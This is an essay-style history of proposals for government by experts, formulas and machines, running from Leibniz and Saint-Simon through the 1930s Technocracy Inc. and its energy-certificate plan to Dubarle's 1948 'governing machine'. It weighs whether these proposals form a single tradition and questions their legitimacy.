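# Technologists and Rule by Machines: The History of the Preference and Whether It Is a Tradition

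## What rule by machines means and where the idea began

Rule by machines means that an automated system makes binding public decisions without routine human review. For about two centuries, some technologists (engineers, applied scientists, systems planners and programmers, and the people who lead them) have argued for versions of it, or for milder steps in the same direction. They thought that experts, formulas or machines would settle public questions better than politicians and voters do. In an early detailed plan from 1819, a French count proposed that engineers draft the nation's public works and scientists approve them. In 2026, people were debating whether to hand government to superintelligent AI, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether the proposals in between form a tradition or only resemble one another.

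### Experts, formulas and machines

Technocracy is government by people chosen for technical expertise instead of by election. A central bank's rate-setting board applies the same arrangement to interest rates alone. Its members are appointed for what they know about money and prices, and they argue with each other before they decide.

Many welfare benefits work by formula. A child benefit might shrink by a set amount for every hundred euros that a family earns above a threshold. The official handling the claim looks up the income and the number of children, does the sum and pays. Two officials with the same file should reach the same figure, and neither can decide that the family deserves more. Somebody exercised judgement earlier, when setting the threshold. This is rule by formula, in which a model or fixed procedure settles the question and officials carry out the result.

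Now suppose that software reads the claim, finds the income too high and sends a refusal, and that no official opens the file unless the applicant appeals. The arithmetic may be the same as before, but no official can now catch a wrong entry in the income register, or a situation the drafters never imagined, before the family is refused. This is rule by machines on a small scale. If an official reads each refusal and can overturn it, the software is only an aid, but an official who approves two hundred refusals an hour is not meaningfully reviewing them.

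Tax offices have used rule-based software for decades, as Tagiew notes in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020). Tagiew uses the term algocracy, which A. Aneesh introduced in 2006. Scholars apply it to government in which algorithms either structure decisions or make them, so it includes much that falls short of rule by machines. Tagiew thought AI of limited scope could feasibly automate lawmaking and the courts, but not the executive, because no such system could react to an unexpected crisis like the Covid-19 pandemic.

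In practice these arrangements combine, as when experts write a formula that a machine applies. But a person can favour one and detest another. Someone who wanted engineers in parliament in 1819, for example, was not proposing that machines govern.

### Goals and means, competence and legitimacy

In a 1958 lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that "where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means," and that these are technical questions, which experts or machines could settle as engineers or doctors settle theirs. He meant this as a warning, because people do not agree about ends, and that disagreement is the central difficulty with rule by machines.

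The central bank shows how the division is supposed to work. A legislature sets the objective, say inflation of two per cent, and the board picks the interest rate that will achieve it. But if a sharp rise in rates would reach the target a year sooner and put many people out of work, the board has to decide how much extra unemployment to accept for reaching it sooner, and its expertise in economics can't settle that. The threshold in the benefit formula also looks like a technical setting but reflects a view about which families ought to get help.

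Any proposal for rule by machines raises the question of who sets the machines' goals. Algorithms, Tagiew wrote, have "no intrinsic preferences and goals unless introduced by human engineers". Systems that learn from training can also acquire aims that nobody specified, which makes the problem worse. In Tagiew's scheme, a dictator would supply the preferences in an algorithmic dictatorship, and the people would supply them in an ideal algorithmic democracy. Tagiew notes that engineers might replace the rich as the main source of governments' goals, take orders from them, or merge with them, but then sets the question aside to get on with the design. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science tells anyone which goal to optimise for. They also report doubts about whether anyone should optimise a society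 at all, since a single measure leaves out so much of what people care about. The claim that a machine would govern better is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies the goal and who chose it.

Competence is also different from legitimacy, the right to rule. A surgeon may know which operation would help and still need the patient's consent. A parliament that mismanages one budget keeps the right to pass the next. So even very good evidence that experts or machines get better results does not by itself answer the objection that nobody authorised them. A defender needs a further premise, such as that good results confer the right to rule, or that the public has knowingly agreed to the arrangement and can withdraw from it.

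### Leibniz and the hope of settling disputes by calculation

The hope that reasoning could replace quarrelling is older than any of the plans for government. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), a German philosopher and mathematician trained as a lawyer, wanted to make arguments as easy to check as sums. In a 1685 text known as *The Art of Discovery*, he wrote that when people disagreed, they could say "Let us calculate" and see who was right.

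The method had two parts. The first was a language in which every concept has a sign that shows what the concept contains. In drafts of 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as the signs. The old definition of a human being is a rational animal, so if "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, "human" is 2 × 3 = 6. The second part was a set of rules for working with the signs. For example, the statement "every human is an animal" is true because 6 divided by 2 leaves no remainder. Multiplication alone handles negative statements badly, so Leibniz moved on to pairs of numbers. He never produced the full catalogue of simple concepts that the scheme required.

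Leibniz had already tried something similar on a political question. In 1669, he published a pamphlet under a false name arguing, in numbered propositions modeled on geometry, that the Polish nobility should elect the German prince Philip William of Neuburg as their king. They elected a Pole, Michał Wiśniowiecki. Leibniz had written the proof for his patron, Baron von Boineburg, who was working for Philip William's candidacy, so the conclusion was settled before he wrote the argument. The pamphlet is an early example of a recurring problem, which is that readers may be able to check the steps of a proof but not how its author chose what to prove.

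Leibniz's proposal comes closest to rule by formula, but even that description is a stretch, because the disputants do the calculation themselves, each can check the other, and nobody governs them. Leibniz did build a calculating machine, which he showed to the Royal Society in London in 1673, but it did arithmetic, and he did not propose that it govern anyone.

### Saint-Simon's three chambers

Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) wanted to reorganise government. He was a French aristocrat who had fought in the American Revolution and then speculated in church lands sold during the French Revolution. His *Letters of an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* (1803) begins with a proposal to open a subscription at Newton's tomb, to which anyone may give any amount. Each subscriber then names three mathematicians and the same number of physicists, chemists, physiologists, writers, painters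 and musicians, and those chosen share the money.

Later in the letters, God speaks to the author in a dream and turns the twenty-one into a governing body, the Council of Newton, with a mathematician in the chair and subordinate councils for the English, French, German and Italian divisions of humanity. Women may subscribe and sit on the councils. The scheme has an annual election, although voters can choose only among scientists and artists. Jean Dautry, who edited Saint-Simon's *Textes choisis* (1951), took the religion of Newton for an allegory. In the full translation reprinted in Anarchy is Order's *Henri de Saint-Simon Reader*, the founder's armies are to bring Asia and Africa under the new religion by force.

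Sixteen years later, Saint-Simon had dropped the temples from his plan and added a constitution. His periodical *L'Organisateur* opened in 1819 with a parable. He argued that France would collapse if it lost its fifty best scientists in each field, its fifty best engineers, bankers, artisans and so on, about three thousand people in all. Losing thirty thousand nobles, courtiers, ministers, bishops and rich proprietors would sadden the French but would not harm the state. After an assassin killed the Duc de Berry, the king's nephew, the authorities prosecuted Saint-Simon as a moral accomplice, but a court acquitted him. The third edition of *L'Organisateur* (1819–20) added a sketch of the new political system, which the economist Friedrich Hayek, a hostile but careful reader, describes in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*.

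Saint-Simon started from the English parliament, which he thought the best system so far invented, and redesigned it with three new chambers. A chamber of invention, made up of 200 engineers and 100 artists, including poets, painters, architects and musicians, would draw up plans for public undertakings. A chamber of examination, with 100 biologists, 100 physicists and 100 mathematicians, would scrutinise and approve the plans. A chamber of execution, made up of the richest and most successful entrepreneurs, would oversee the work. One of the parliament's first tasks would be to write a new law of property, on whatever basis most favoured production, which would have let engineers and manufacturers decide what people may own.

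Saint-Simon argued that when a society merely orders its rulers to make it happy, without settling how, it leaves its direction to their arbitrary decision. He proposed giving society a definite purpose, which was to apply the knowledge in the sciences, the fine arts and the crafts to satisfying human needs. Competent people could then find the answer to every remaining question. Decisions would follow from "scientific demonstrations, absolutely independent of all human will", and anyone educated enough to understand them could discuss them. Command would shrink to police work, which ordinary citizens could largely share among themselves, and arbitrariness, incapacity and intrigue would disappear.

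Saint-Simon's argument is weakest on how society chooses its purpose. He insisted that society as a whole would set its own direction, but he also held that this direction follows from the nature of things, so that people "have only to recognize" its justice. That leaves the public nothing to choose. A farmer who would accept less prosperity to keep the land as it is would have no seat in any of his chambers and, on his account, would simply have failed to recognise that the direction is just. Hayek objected that the whole idea stretches the methods of science and engineering far beyond the field where they belong.

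People who worked with Saint-Simon had objected sooner. His young collaborator Augustin Thierry, later a famous historian, left him after a quarrel in which Saint-Simon reportedly said that he could not imagine association without government by someone, and Thierry replied that he could not imagine it without liberty. In 1817 most of the liberal backers of Saint-Simon's journal *L'Industrie* withdrew, saying publicly that its principles were destructive to social order and incompatible with liberty. Thierry and the backers were questioning the legitimacy of such rule, not the competence of engineers.

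In later works Saint-Simon shifted his emphasis from scientists to businessmen. He wanted entrepreneurs to prepare the national budget and the largest Paris banks to coordinate industry, all in the interest of the poorest and most numerous class. He also kept the king. An 1825 essay in the Anarchy is Order reader names scientists, artists and industrialists as the fittest to manage the nation's affairs, and leaves the monarch on top of the social pyramid as a "magnificent diamond" who decides nothing of general interest without their approval. All of this is rule by experts. Saint-Simon's talk of demonstrations independent of human will points towards rule by formula, but he never wrote a formula down.

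### Who wrote "the administration of things"

Ben Kafka, a historian of media, reports in *The Administration of Things* that Saint-Simon did not write the slogan usually attributed to him, that the government of persons will give way to the administration of things. Berlin, for example, called it Saint-Simon's "famous phrase". Several people wrote parts of the slogan, and they did not mean the same thing.

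| Date | Writer | Wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | Probably Jacques Peuchet, a Paris administrator | "the administration of things and the government of people", both as tasks of one city assembly | Kafka |
| 1819–20 | Auguste Comte, in letters that appeared in Saint-Simon's *L'Organisateur* | Society will no longer need "government", only "administration" | Hayek |
| 1821–23 | Saint-Simon | Administrative or industrial organisation will replace the governmental or military kind | Hayek |
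| 1822, again in 1824 | Auguste Comte | "The government of things replaces that of men" | Kafka |
| 1878 | Friedrich Engels | "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things" | Kafka |

Comte, the future founder of positivism, became Saint-Simon's secretary in 1817, aged nineteen. The École Polytechnique, France's elite engineering school, had expelled him the year before for leading an act of insubordination. His essay of 1822 appeared as an instalment of Saint-Simon's *Catéchisme des industriels*. Saint-Simon wanted the credit, but Comte insisted on his own name. Kafka thinks the complicated printing history explains why later readers confused the two.

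Kafka shows that the "things" in Comte's sentence were more than physical goods. Comte cited Montesquieu, for whom laws are necessary relations that arise from the nature of things, and "things" in that sense include climate, customs and history. Comte wanted such laws, once scientists had discovered them, to replace anyone's arbitrary will, whether a king's or a people's. He said the disadvantages of arbitrary power would be greater than ever if society as a whole held it over itself. He also looked forward to the end of liberty of conscience in politics, since, he said, no such liberty exists in astronomy or physics.

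Kafka's finding concerns only the exact words, so Saint-Simon could still be the source of the idea. Saint-Simon wrote that an enlightened society "needs only to be administered" and that the action of one person on another always harms the species, whereas action on things is useful. The introductory essay in the Anarchy is Order reader quotes both remarks and concludes that Engels took the idea directly from Saint-Simon, although its writer also could not find Engels's phrase in the works of Saint-Simon or his disciples. Saint-Simon's ideas are hard to separate from those of his followers. The collected edition, 47 volumes published between 1865 and 1878, mixes his works with those of his follower Prosper Enfantin, and a council that Enfantin had set up to carry out his last wishes published it, according to a note in La Vie des idées (2013).

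Saint-Simon's followers did more than he did to spread the doctrine. He died in May 1825 to almost general indifference, according to Picon's *Industrie et régénération sociale* (2016). Within weeks his friends had formed an association and planned a journal. Enfantin, another man who had left the Polytechnique without finishing, became the leading figure and turned the school into something close to a church, which made it famous and then ridiculous. Comte's essay was required reading among the followers. After the church failed, many members went into railways, canals and banking. Enfantin helped found the Paris–Lyon–Mediterranean railway, and the Pereire brothers started the Crédit Mobilier, a bank they intended as a centre for directing whole industries according to one programme.

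The doctrine reached Germany early. *L'Organisateur* had a considerable number of readers there, Gustave d'Eichthal promoted his teacher Comte's essay in Berlin in 1824, and the political writer Friedrich Buchholz published articles on Saint-Simon in 1826 and 1827. General interest began only in the autumn of 1830, and newspapers, travellers and a great many pamphlets sustained it for the next two or three years. Moses Hess, who had visited Paris in those years, introduced Engels to socialist theory, and Lorenz von Stein's widely read book of 1842 laid out the whole Saint-Simonian system in German. This evidence, collected by Hayek, makes it very likely that Engels knew the ideas, but it does not show where he found the words. The nearest match is Peuchet's phrase of 1789, and nothing in Kafka's account connects Peuchet with Engels.

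Engels used the thought twice. In one passage, quoted in an ABC-CLIO reference entry, he credits Saint-Simon with the idea that "political rule over men" would turn into "an administration of things". In the other, more famous passage, the state dies out once no class remains for it to hold down. Here Engels left out Comte's experts. He took "things" to mean objects, such as goods and the processes that make them, and assumed that workers would know how to manage them. In 1920 the Bolsheviks Nikolai Bukharin and Evgenii Preobrazhensky took the word even more literally, listing machinery, buildings and locomotives, and expected every healthy adult to take a turn at administration. People could therefore use the same phrase to argue for handing politics to scientists or for letting anybody do the job. In 1973 the sociologist Daniel Bell nevertheless called the administration of things "the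 hallmark of technocracy".

### Four tests of a tradition

A shared slogan is therefore poor evidence of a shared idea. A set of cases should meet four conditions to count as one tradition.

1. **The same claim recurs.** It has to be specific about who or what decides, over which matters, and what remains for voters. "Experts should have more say" is too loose, since almost any government with a public works department would qualify.
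2. **People make it for the same reasons.** One person may want a machine in charge because politicians take bribes, and another because an economy has too many moving parts for any committee. They agree on the remedy and would part company as soon as an honest politician or a faster committee turned up.
3. **Transmission is on record.** Transmission means that an idea passed from one group to a later one by reading, teaching, membership or family, and that a letter, a citation or a membership list shows it. Likeness alone does not count, however striking.
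4. **The later people see themselves as heirs.** They name their predecessors and claim them.

Loose versions of the first test are easy to pass, and the third requires most of the historical work.

Two other accounts compete with the idea of a tradition. One is repeated invention, in which people who work on problems with checkable answers find politics wasteful and propose to run it like their own work, without getting the idea from a predecessor. Hayek believed in Saint-Simon's influence more than most, but he recognized this possibility. He wrote that it would be even more significant if a similar situation had produced similar ideas elsewhere without any contact, and he wondered whether people who already held such ideas had simply found their way to Saint-Simon. If repeated invention is right, the claims and the reasons should match from case to case, but researchers should repeatedly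 fail to find written evidence that one case influenced another.

The other account is that later critics grouped the cases together. On this account, the cases have little in common apart from the people who dislike them. Hayek is both a source for the history and an example of such a critic. In *Engineers and Planners*, an excerpt from the same book, he called the popularity of economic planning "directly traceable" to habits of thought that he ascribed to engineers, and he wrote of illusions that had seduced scientifically trained minds since Saint-Simon. Dautry, a Marxist with different grievances, described the Saint-Simonians who made their peace with capitalism after 1832 as "technocrates", a twentieth-century word that none of them could have used of himself. More recently, the historian Jill Lepore has linked present-day technology leaders to Technocracy Inc., a North American organisation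 of the 1930s. Critics may be right about the connections they draw. But if grouping is the full explanation, the label will come from opponents, and the supposed heirs will never have mentioned, or even heard of, their supposed predecessors.

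## The technocracy movement in North America, 1919 to the 1940s

William Henry Smyth, an engineer in Berkeley, California, coined the word technocracy in 1919, a hundred years after Saint-Simon planned his chambers of engineers and scientists. Smyth had watched the United States fight the First World War by pooling its scientific knowledge, technical talent and labour under the national government, and he wanted the country to run its industry the same way in peacetime. Some of his essays appeared in the journal *Industrial Management* and the *Berkeley Gazette* before he collected them in *Technocracy, first, second and third series. Social universals* (1921). He proposed a national council of scientists, ranking above every other institution, which would advise people on how to live and how to reach their goals. He called the scheme industrial democracy and wrote that the people should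 decide the nation's ultimate purpose by consensus. The movement that later made his word famous left out this role for the people.

### Veblen's engineers

In the same year, the economist Thorstein Veblen was publishing the magazine essays that became *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that engineers already did the real work of managing American industry, but for owners who made more money by holding output down and keeping prices up. In earlier books he had expected industrial workers to change this, and now he looked to engineers. *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (Stabile, 1987) attributes both positions to the activism Veblen was reacting to, first among workers and later among engineers.

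Veblen thought that if the technicians went on strike together, they could stop the country's industry within a few weeks. They could then abolish absentee ownership, meaning the ownership of productive property by people who do not work with it. A "soviet of technicians", or council, would take over the economy. Its small executive would consist of experts on resources, transport and the distribution of goods, with economists to advise them. Veblen would have barred anyone trained in business from a responsible post, because he believed they could think about production only in terms of profit.

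Veblen also wrote that the technicians would be helpless without "the tolerant consent of the population at large" and the active support of workers in transport and the main industries, and they had neither. Americans, he wrote, saw technicians as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks", and the technicians were fairly contented employees. He opened his last chapter by saying that there was no need to fear a revolution of this kind, and no hope of one. He is so ironic throughout that it is hard to tell how much he wanted it.

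Howard Scott badly wanted a technocracy. He lived in New York's Greenwich Village, had a mysterious past and called himself an engineer. In 1919 he, Thorstein Veblen and others formed the Technical Alliance, whose members included the economist Stuart Chase and Charles Steinmetz, the electrical engineer at General Electric. *Technocracy 2.0*, a 2026 essay in the Brooklyn Rail, describes the Alliance's members as agreeing on little except that capitalism was wasteful. The group did some research on that waste, partly with the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, and broke up in 1921.

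Scott later claimed that he had developed his ideas independently of Veblen. Temple (1944), in *Technocracy*, thought this might well be true, although the two men used similar language. (Paul Temple was the pen name of Hal Draper, an American Marxist who wrote one of the most thorough criticisms of the movement while it was still active.) Scott and Veblen knew each other and belonged to the same small organisation, so Scott had every opportunity to learn from him.

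### The energy survey and the winter of 1932–33

The Depression gave Scott a second chance. M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist at Columbia University, urged him to revive the Alliance, and Walter Rautenstrauch, who had founded the university's department of industrial engineering, housed the revived group there. It called itself the Committee on Technocracy and began an energy survey of North America. It planned to measure how much energy and human labour each industry used to make its products, and how those amounts had changed as machines improved.

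The technocrats already had an explanation for what they expected to find. They argued that machines let factories make more goods with fewer hours of work. Most people live on wages for their hours, so as hours fall, they can no longer buy everything the factories can make. Owners then cut production to protect prices, which puts more people out of work. The technocrats concluded that the country was poor because it could produce so much, and that no reform that kept wages and prices would help.

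At least a quarter of American workers were unemployed that winter, and the theory caught on quickly. The *New York Times* printed more than a hundred items mentioning technocracy between December 1932 and February 1933. About twenty books on it appeared within a year (Argyle, *The Last Utopians*, 2018). American Heritage's *The Engineered Society* (2025), which draws on the historian William Akin, suggests that technocracy clubs may have had as many as 250,000 members at their height.

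Scott's claims and background did not hold up under the attention. He liked to cite a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with two workers, but Temple pointed out that it also needed some thirty-five trucks to keep it supplied and a large gang of labourers to build its feeder lanes by hand. Scott had little formal education, and after the war a government investigation of the nitrates project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where he had worked, had charged him with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship".

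On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to answer his critics in a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before four hundred bankers, industrialists, economists and artists and a national radio audience. He rambled, and said little except that things were bad and would get worse without technocracy. Within days Rautenstrauch and the president of Columbia distanced the university from him. The American Engineering Council, which represented the profession, called technocracy "the cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". The Committee split: some members joined groups that leaned towards gradual reform, while Scott and Hubbert formed Technocracy Inc., which wanted to replace the whole system. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) follows this division through the movement's history.

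### The Technate

The new organisation, Technocracy, Inc., set out its plan in the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), and credits Hubbert with much of the unsigned text. Students worked through lessons on matter, energy, engines, minerals and growth curves before they reached the proposed government in Lesson 21. The On Line Technocracy Study Course project's *The Design* (2010) reproduces that lesson.

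The technocrats' new state, the Technate, would run all of North America as one organisation. It would have between fifty and a hundred divisions called functional sequences, each responsible for one large kind of work, such as transport, communication, agriculture, steel, education or public health. Separate divisions would handle research, foreign relations, the armed forces and police, and disputes between people. There would be no lawyers or juries, and investigators would settle disputes by "the most impersonal and scientific methods available". The technocrats would also replace countries, states and counties with numbered rectangles, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, so that New York City was in rectangle 7340.

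The technocrats took their method of choosing leaders from the Bell Telephone system, whose operating staff of 300,000 kept a complicated network working day and night. Its engineers were not elected. People who knew both the job and the candidate appointed them, and if they chose badly, they soon saw it in the work and could move the person elsewhere. The Technate would fill every job the same way. When a sequence needed a new director, the officers ranking just below that post would nominate candidates from the sequence's members, and a body called the Continental Control would choose one.

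The Continental Control would consist of the directors themselves, about a hundred people, who would appoint any new directors. They would also choose one of themselves as Continental Director, the chief executive, who would serve until retirement or death. Two-thirds of the directors could veto the Continental Director's decisions or, after bringing charges, remove him, but nobody outside the group could remove him or any other director.

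In *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement, Harold Fezer (1938) presented purchasing power as the only means by which an individual could take part in directing society. He meant this as a point in the system's favor. People would continually send the administration their orders through what they bought, without representatives or referendums. If they bought more shoes and fewer hats, the Technate would adjust. But they could not use their purchases to keep a valley undammed, disband a police unit or dismiss a director.

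The technocrats did not ask citizens to choose the objective either. They said the system would produce a high standard of living and good public health, with little unnecessary labour or waste of resources, and that no one could stop the trend towards it. They therefore considered it "irrelevant" whether people might prefer another goal.

### Energy certificates

Money had to go as well. Scott complained that the dollar was a measuring rod that kept changing length, since the same dollar buys more shoes in one year than in another. The energy that a factory needs to make a pair of shoes stays the same until somebody changes the process. The technocrats therefore proposed to keep all accounts in units of energy. The system in Lesson 21 would have worked like this:

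1. The Continental Control considers the available equipment and fuel and what the population needs, and sets the most energy that the continent may use over the next two years.
2. It subtracts the energy for shared purposes, such as new factories, roads, houses, schools, hospitals and local transport.
3. It divides the rest equally among all adults, men and women alike. Nobody gets more for working harder, and retired people get the same as everyone else.
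4. Accountants find the energy cost of each product by dividing the energy that a process consumes by the number of items it turns out.
5. A buyer signs a certificate, which resembles a blank cheque, and the shop marks it with the item and its energy cost. The distribution office subtracts the cost from the buyer's balance and adds the purchase to its record of what people want.
6. At the end of the two years the office cancels whatever people have not spent, and everybody starts again with a new allowance.

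This example uses invented figures for a Technate of 100 adults. The Control allows 1,000,000 units of energy for the period and sets aside 400,000 for shared purposes, which leaves 6,000 for each adult. The shoe industry uses 20,000 units, including the leather and the transport, to make 400 pairs, so a pair costs 50 units. A woman who buys two pairs has 5,900 units left. If she has spent 4,500 units in all by the end of the period, she loses the other 1,500, and the coal that would have supplied them is not mined.

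The certificates expired because the technocrats blamed depressions on swings in buying. When people save money, they buy less and factories slow down, and when they spend it later, they claim goods that nobody planned to make. Certificates that expired at the end of a planning period could not be saved for the next one, and people would not need savings because their income was guaranteed for life. The period was two years because the slowest industrial cycles on the continent, including crops such as Cuban sugar cane, took a little over a year. Fezer gave 14 to 15 months instead.

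Certificates were valid only for the person named on them, so nobody could give away, lend, gamble or steal them. The technocrats thought this would end bribery and prevent anyone from collecting enough purchasing power to buy control of industry, as they thought had happened with money. They applied the same logic to property. According to Fezer, people would own little more than their clothes and personal implements, and would pay for the use of a car by time and distance.

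The certificates also gave the government a record of the buyer's sex, age group, district and exact job. In Fezer's sample certificate, the eleventh of 22 blowing-engine operators in a blast-furnace department buys size 11 shoes for 23 units at 9:05 p.m. and has 13,067 units left. Fezer noted that officials could, if necessary, use the purchases to trace a person's movements across the continent.

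Under the technocrats' plan, experts would have ruled the Technate with far better measurements than any government of the time had, but no machine would have made decisions. The technocrats compared their headquarters to the control panel of a power plant, and wrote that its readings would let the staff "know exactly what to do at all times". If that were true, the directors would have had nothing left to decide, and the Technate would have been a case of rule by formula. But the plan left them many decisions, beginning with the size of the energy budget.

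### Whether production has one right answer

The technocrats could do without elections only if running an economy was a technical matter on which competent people with the same data would agree. To argue that it was, they used the example of the telephone system, where a circuit that breaks the laws of electricity will not work even if the chief engineer orders it. When two circuits both work, engineers test them and use the better one, so an election would add nothing.

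That is right about circuits, where people agree on the goal, which was Berlin's condition for leaving a question to experts. Lesson 21 includes this condition in its claim that experiment decides "as long as telephone service is the final criterion", but there is no single criterion for running a continent.

Suppose that doctors in the invented Technate ask for a hospital that would take 100,000 units of energy. Shared purposes would then take 500,000 units, and each adult's allowance would fall from 6,000 to 5,000. Engineers can calculate this exactly. But whether the hospital is worth it depends on how much people care about medical treatment compared with everything else they could do with 1,000 units, and two excellent engineers could disagree about that. The technocrats came close to admitting this when they listed as an advantage of their system that the general standard of living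 could be "arbitrarily set". In the Technate, the Continental Control would set it.

Energy is also a poor measure of the other things production uses. Fezer left human effort out of the accounts because it made up less than two per cent of all the energy used. If a mine could save a little coal by keeping people underground for an extra hour, the accounts would therefore show an improvement. The technocrats did not want that, and they expected machines to reduce work to about twenty years of a person's life. But this gave them two aims, saving energy and saving labour, and they could not use energy measurements to decide how much coal an hour of a miner's time was worth.

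Temple made a related objection about scarcity. A dress sewn by hand may take less energy than one made by machines in a factory, so it would cost fewer units and many women would want it, but there are only so many seamstresses. In a market, the price of the dress would rise until fewer people wanted it. In the Technate, the price could change only if the production process did, so queues, a lottery or an official would have had to decide who got the dresses. Scarce machines and raw materials raise the same difficulty, because a product's energy cost does not show how badly other industries need them.

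The technocrats answered that goods would be abundant. They thought that a person can consume only so much in a day, and that the allowance would probably be more than most people cared to spend. Fezer accepted that certificates would not suit a society living in scarcity. Temple replied that certificates are a form of rationing, and that nobody needs to ration bread when there is enough for everyone. This is a good reply, but certificates would still have a use, since they would record what people wanted. The reply does show that abundance cannot justify the fixed prices. Prices hardly matter where goods are plentiful, and some goods, such as hand-sewn dresses, would stay scarce however much coal the continent had.

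### The argument over power

Other critics asked why engineers should have so much power. The British socialist S. G. Hobson objected in *Functional socialism* (1936) that technical knowledge is "widely diffused throughout the whole working population", and that theorists are helpless without skilled workers in the shops. The technocrats based their case on competence, but if a machinist knows things about production that the director does not, competence is no reason to let only the director's circle choose the next director. The poet Archibald MacLeish disliked technocracy's picture of human beings. He wrote that it required man only to obey the laws of physics and "measure his life in ergs", which are units of energy.

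Temple called the movement fascist. In a second article, *A Totalitarian Fantasy*, Temple (1944) wrote that the technocrats' most insistent political theme was an attack on all democratic ideas and methods. By then they had uniforms, a salute and a leader, so the comparison had some basis. Unlike the fascist states, the Technate would have given every adult, including women, the same income. But its government would have been objectionable whether or not it was fascist, because a hundred people who appointed one another would have controlled the food, jobs, courts and police.

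The technocrats replied that even democracies never put the fundamental questions to a popular vote. John Darvill, who led the movement in British Columbia decades later, told Argyle that passengers on a plane do not vote on who should be the pilot. But passengers do choose their flight, and few would board a plane if the pilot also picked the destination and could be dismissed only by other pilots.

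Mostly, though, the technocrats refused on principle to debate opponents. Temple quotes their official reason: "You can't argue with facts. All we present are facts." They compared their predictions to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. In 1938 an official pamphlet announced that the price system would reach its limits around 1943, but people were still using money when Temple wrote in 1944.

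### The Canadian ban

Technocracy Inc. was strongest in the West, from Los Angeles to Vancouver and across the Canadian prairies. Members wore grey suits, drove grey cars and used the yin-yang symbol as their emblem. For many it was also a social club. There was an orchestra in Vancouver, and a guard of honour in grey attended a Winnipeg wedding. The organization proposed to put engineers in power, but few engineers joined. The Brooklyn Rail notes that writers and artists, including the science-fiction author Ray Bradbury, were more interested.

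In June 1940, with the war in Europe going badly, the Canadian government banned the movement. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons on 16 July that one of its objectives was to overthrow the government and the constitution by force. The police padlocked its offices and took away records and furniture. Argyle's account mentions two prosecutions. A court acquitted Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor in Regina and the future grandfather of Elon Musk, of belonging to an illegal organisation. F. E. Demorest of Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, was ordered to pay $25 for placing a newspaper advertisement against the ban, but an appeal court overturned the conviction. The government lifted the ban on 15 October 1943 without explaining why.

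The government's reasons for the ban are also unclear. Scott blamed his plan for "total conscription", under which the state would conscript money and industry as well as soldiers. His delegates had presented it to a conference of western municipalities on 1 June 1940, shortly before the ban. Argyle found that the national archives were still withholding some of the files more than sixty years later. The authorities produced no evidence that the technocrats advocated violence, and King's charge is hard to reconcile with their doctrine, since they expected the system to collapse without their help. They did openly plan a continent in which Canada and its parliament would no longer exist, which a wartime government was unlikely to overlook. But the Mulroney Institute counts more than thirty organisations outlawed under the same wartime regulations, and those banned in June 1940 included the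 Jehovah's Witnesses. The ban is therefore weak evidence that anyone in Ottawa thought rule by engineers was close.

The Canadian members regrouped after the war. In July 1947, 600 technocrats' cars drove in convoy from Los Angeles into British Columbia, and 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak in Vancouver. The movement then faded. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes its earlier decline to the lack of a political philosophy that could reconcile an aristocracy of technicians with democracy. Others give more weight to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which put people back to work. The New Deal can't explain the first collapse, because the newspapers turned on Scott in January 1933, before Roosevelt took office in March, but it may explain why the public never came back. Adair adds that people who expect the old order to fall soon have little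 reason to help bring it down. Writing in 1970, he found no discernible effect on society from some thirty-seven years of the movement.

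## The governing machine debated by early cyberneticians, 1948 to 1964

The technocrats planned to run a continent, but they had no machine that could make decisions for them. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and people soon asked whether such machines could govern. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, raised the question in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In that book Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France.

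### Dubarle's machine

Dubarle started from machines that already worked or that he expected soon. Anti-aircraft gunners had a device that took an aircraft's path so far, allowed for the pilot's knowledge that he was under fire, and estimated where he would most probably be next. A chess machine would look several moves ahead and pick the best one. The *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would do both of these things with a whole population:

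1. It collects data, for example on production, the market and public opinion.
2. It combines them with the average psychology of human beings and the measures open to the government, and works out how the situation will most probably develop.
3. It selects the most favourable decision, within limits, as a chess machine selects a move.

For the third step, Dubarle relied on game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann had developed to analyse contests in which each player chooses a strategy while expecting the others to choose theirs well. Dubarle thought of politics as such a game, with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player everywhere and the only one coordinating all the partial decisions. Suppose grain merchants hold back their stock to force up the price. The state has already estimated how long they can afford to wait and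 ordered enough foreign grain to outlast them, so they must sell now or go bankrupt. Dubarle wrote that the state could force everyone to choose between ruin and cooperation without using violence, just by playing the game.

He had some hope that the machine might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual methods, though he added, "for good or ill, who knows?" But he doubted that its predictions would stay accurate, because people react to results and so change the rules of the game. The Gallup poll had just failed to foresee President Truman's re-election. If a government forecasts a sugar shortage for next month, for example, people buy sugar this week and the forecast is wrong.

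Dubarle could see only two ways to make the predictions stable. Either most people would have to be unaware of what was going on, so that skilled players could exploit them, or they would have to trust one or a few privileged players enough to let those players decide. On this argument, accurate prediction requires people to lose their say in government, even if nobody abuses the machine. The conditions may be too strict. When a central bank announces an inflation target, people who believe it may set wages and prices accordingly and help it come true, although this is a mild case of Dubarle's second condition because it depends on their trusting the bank.

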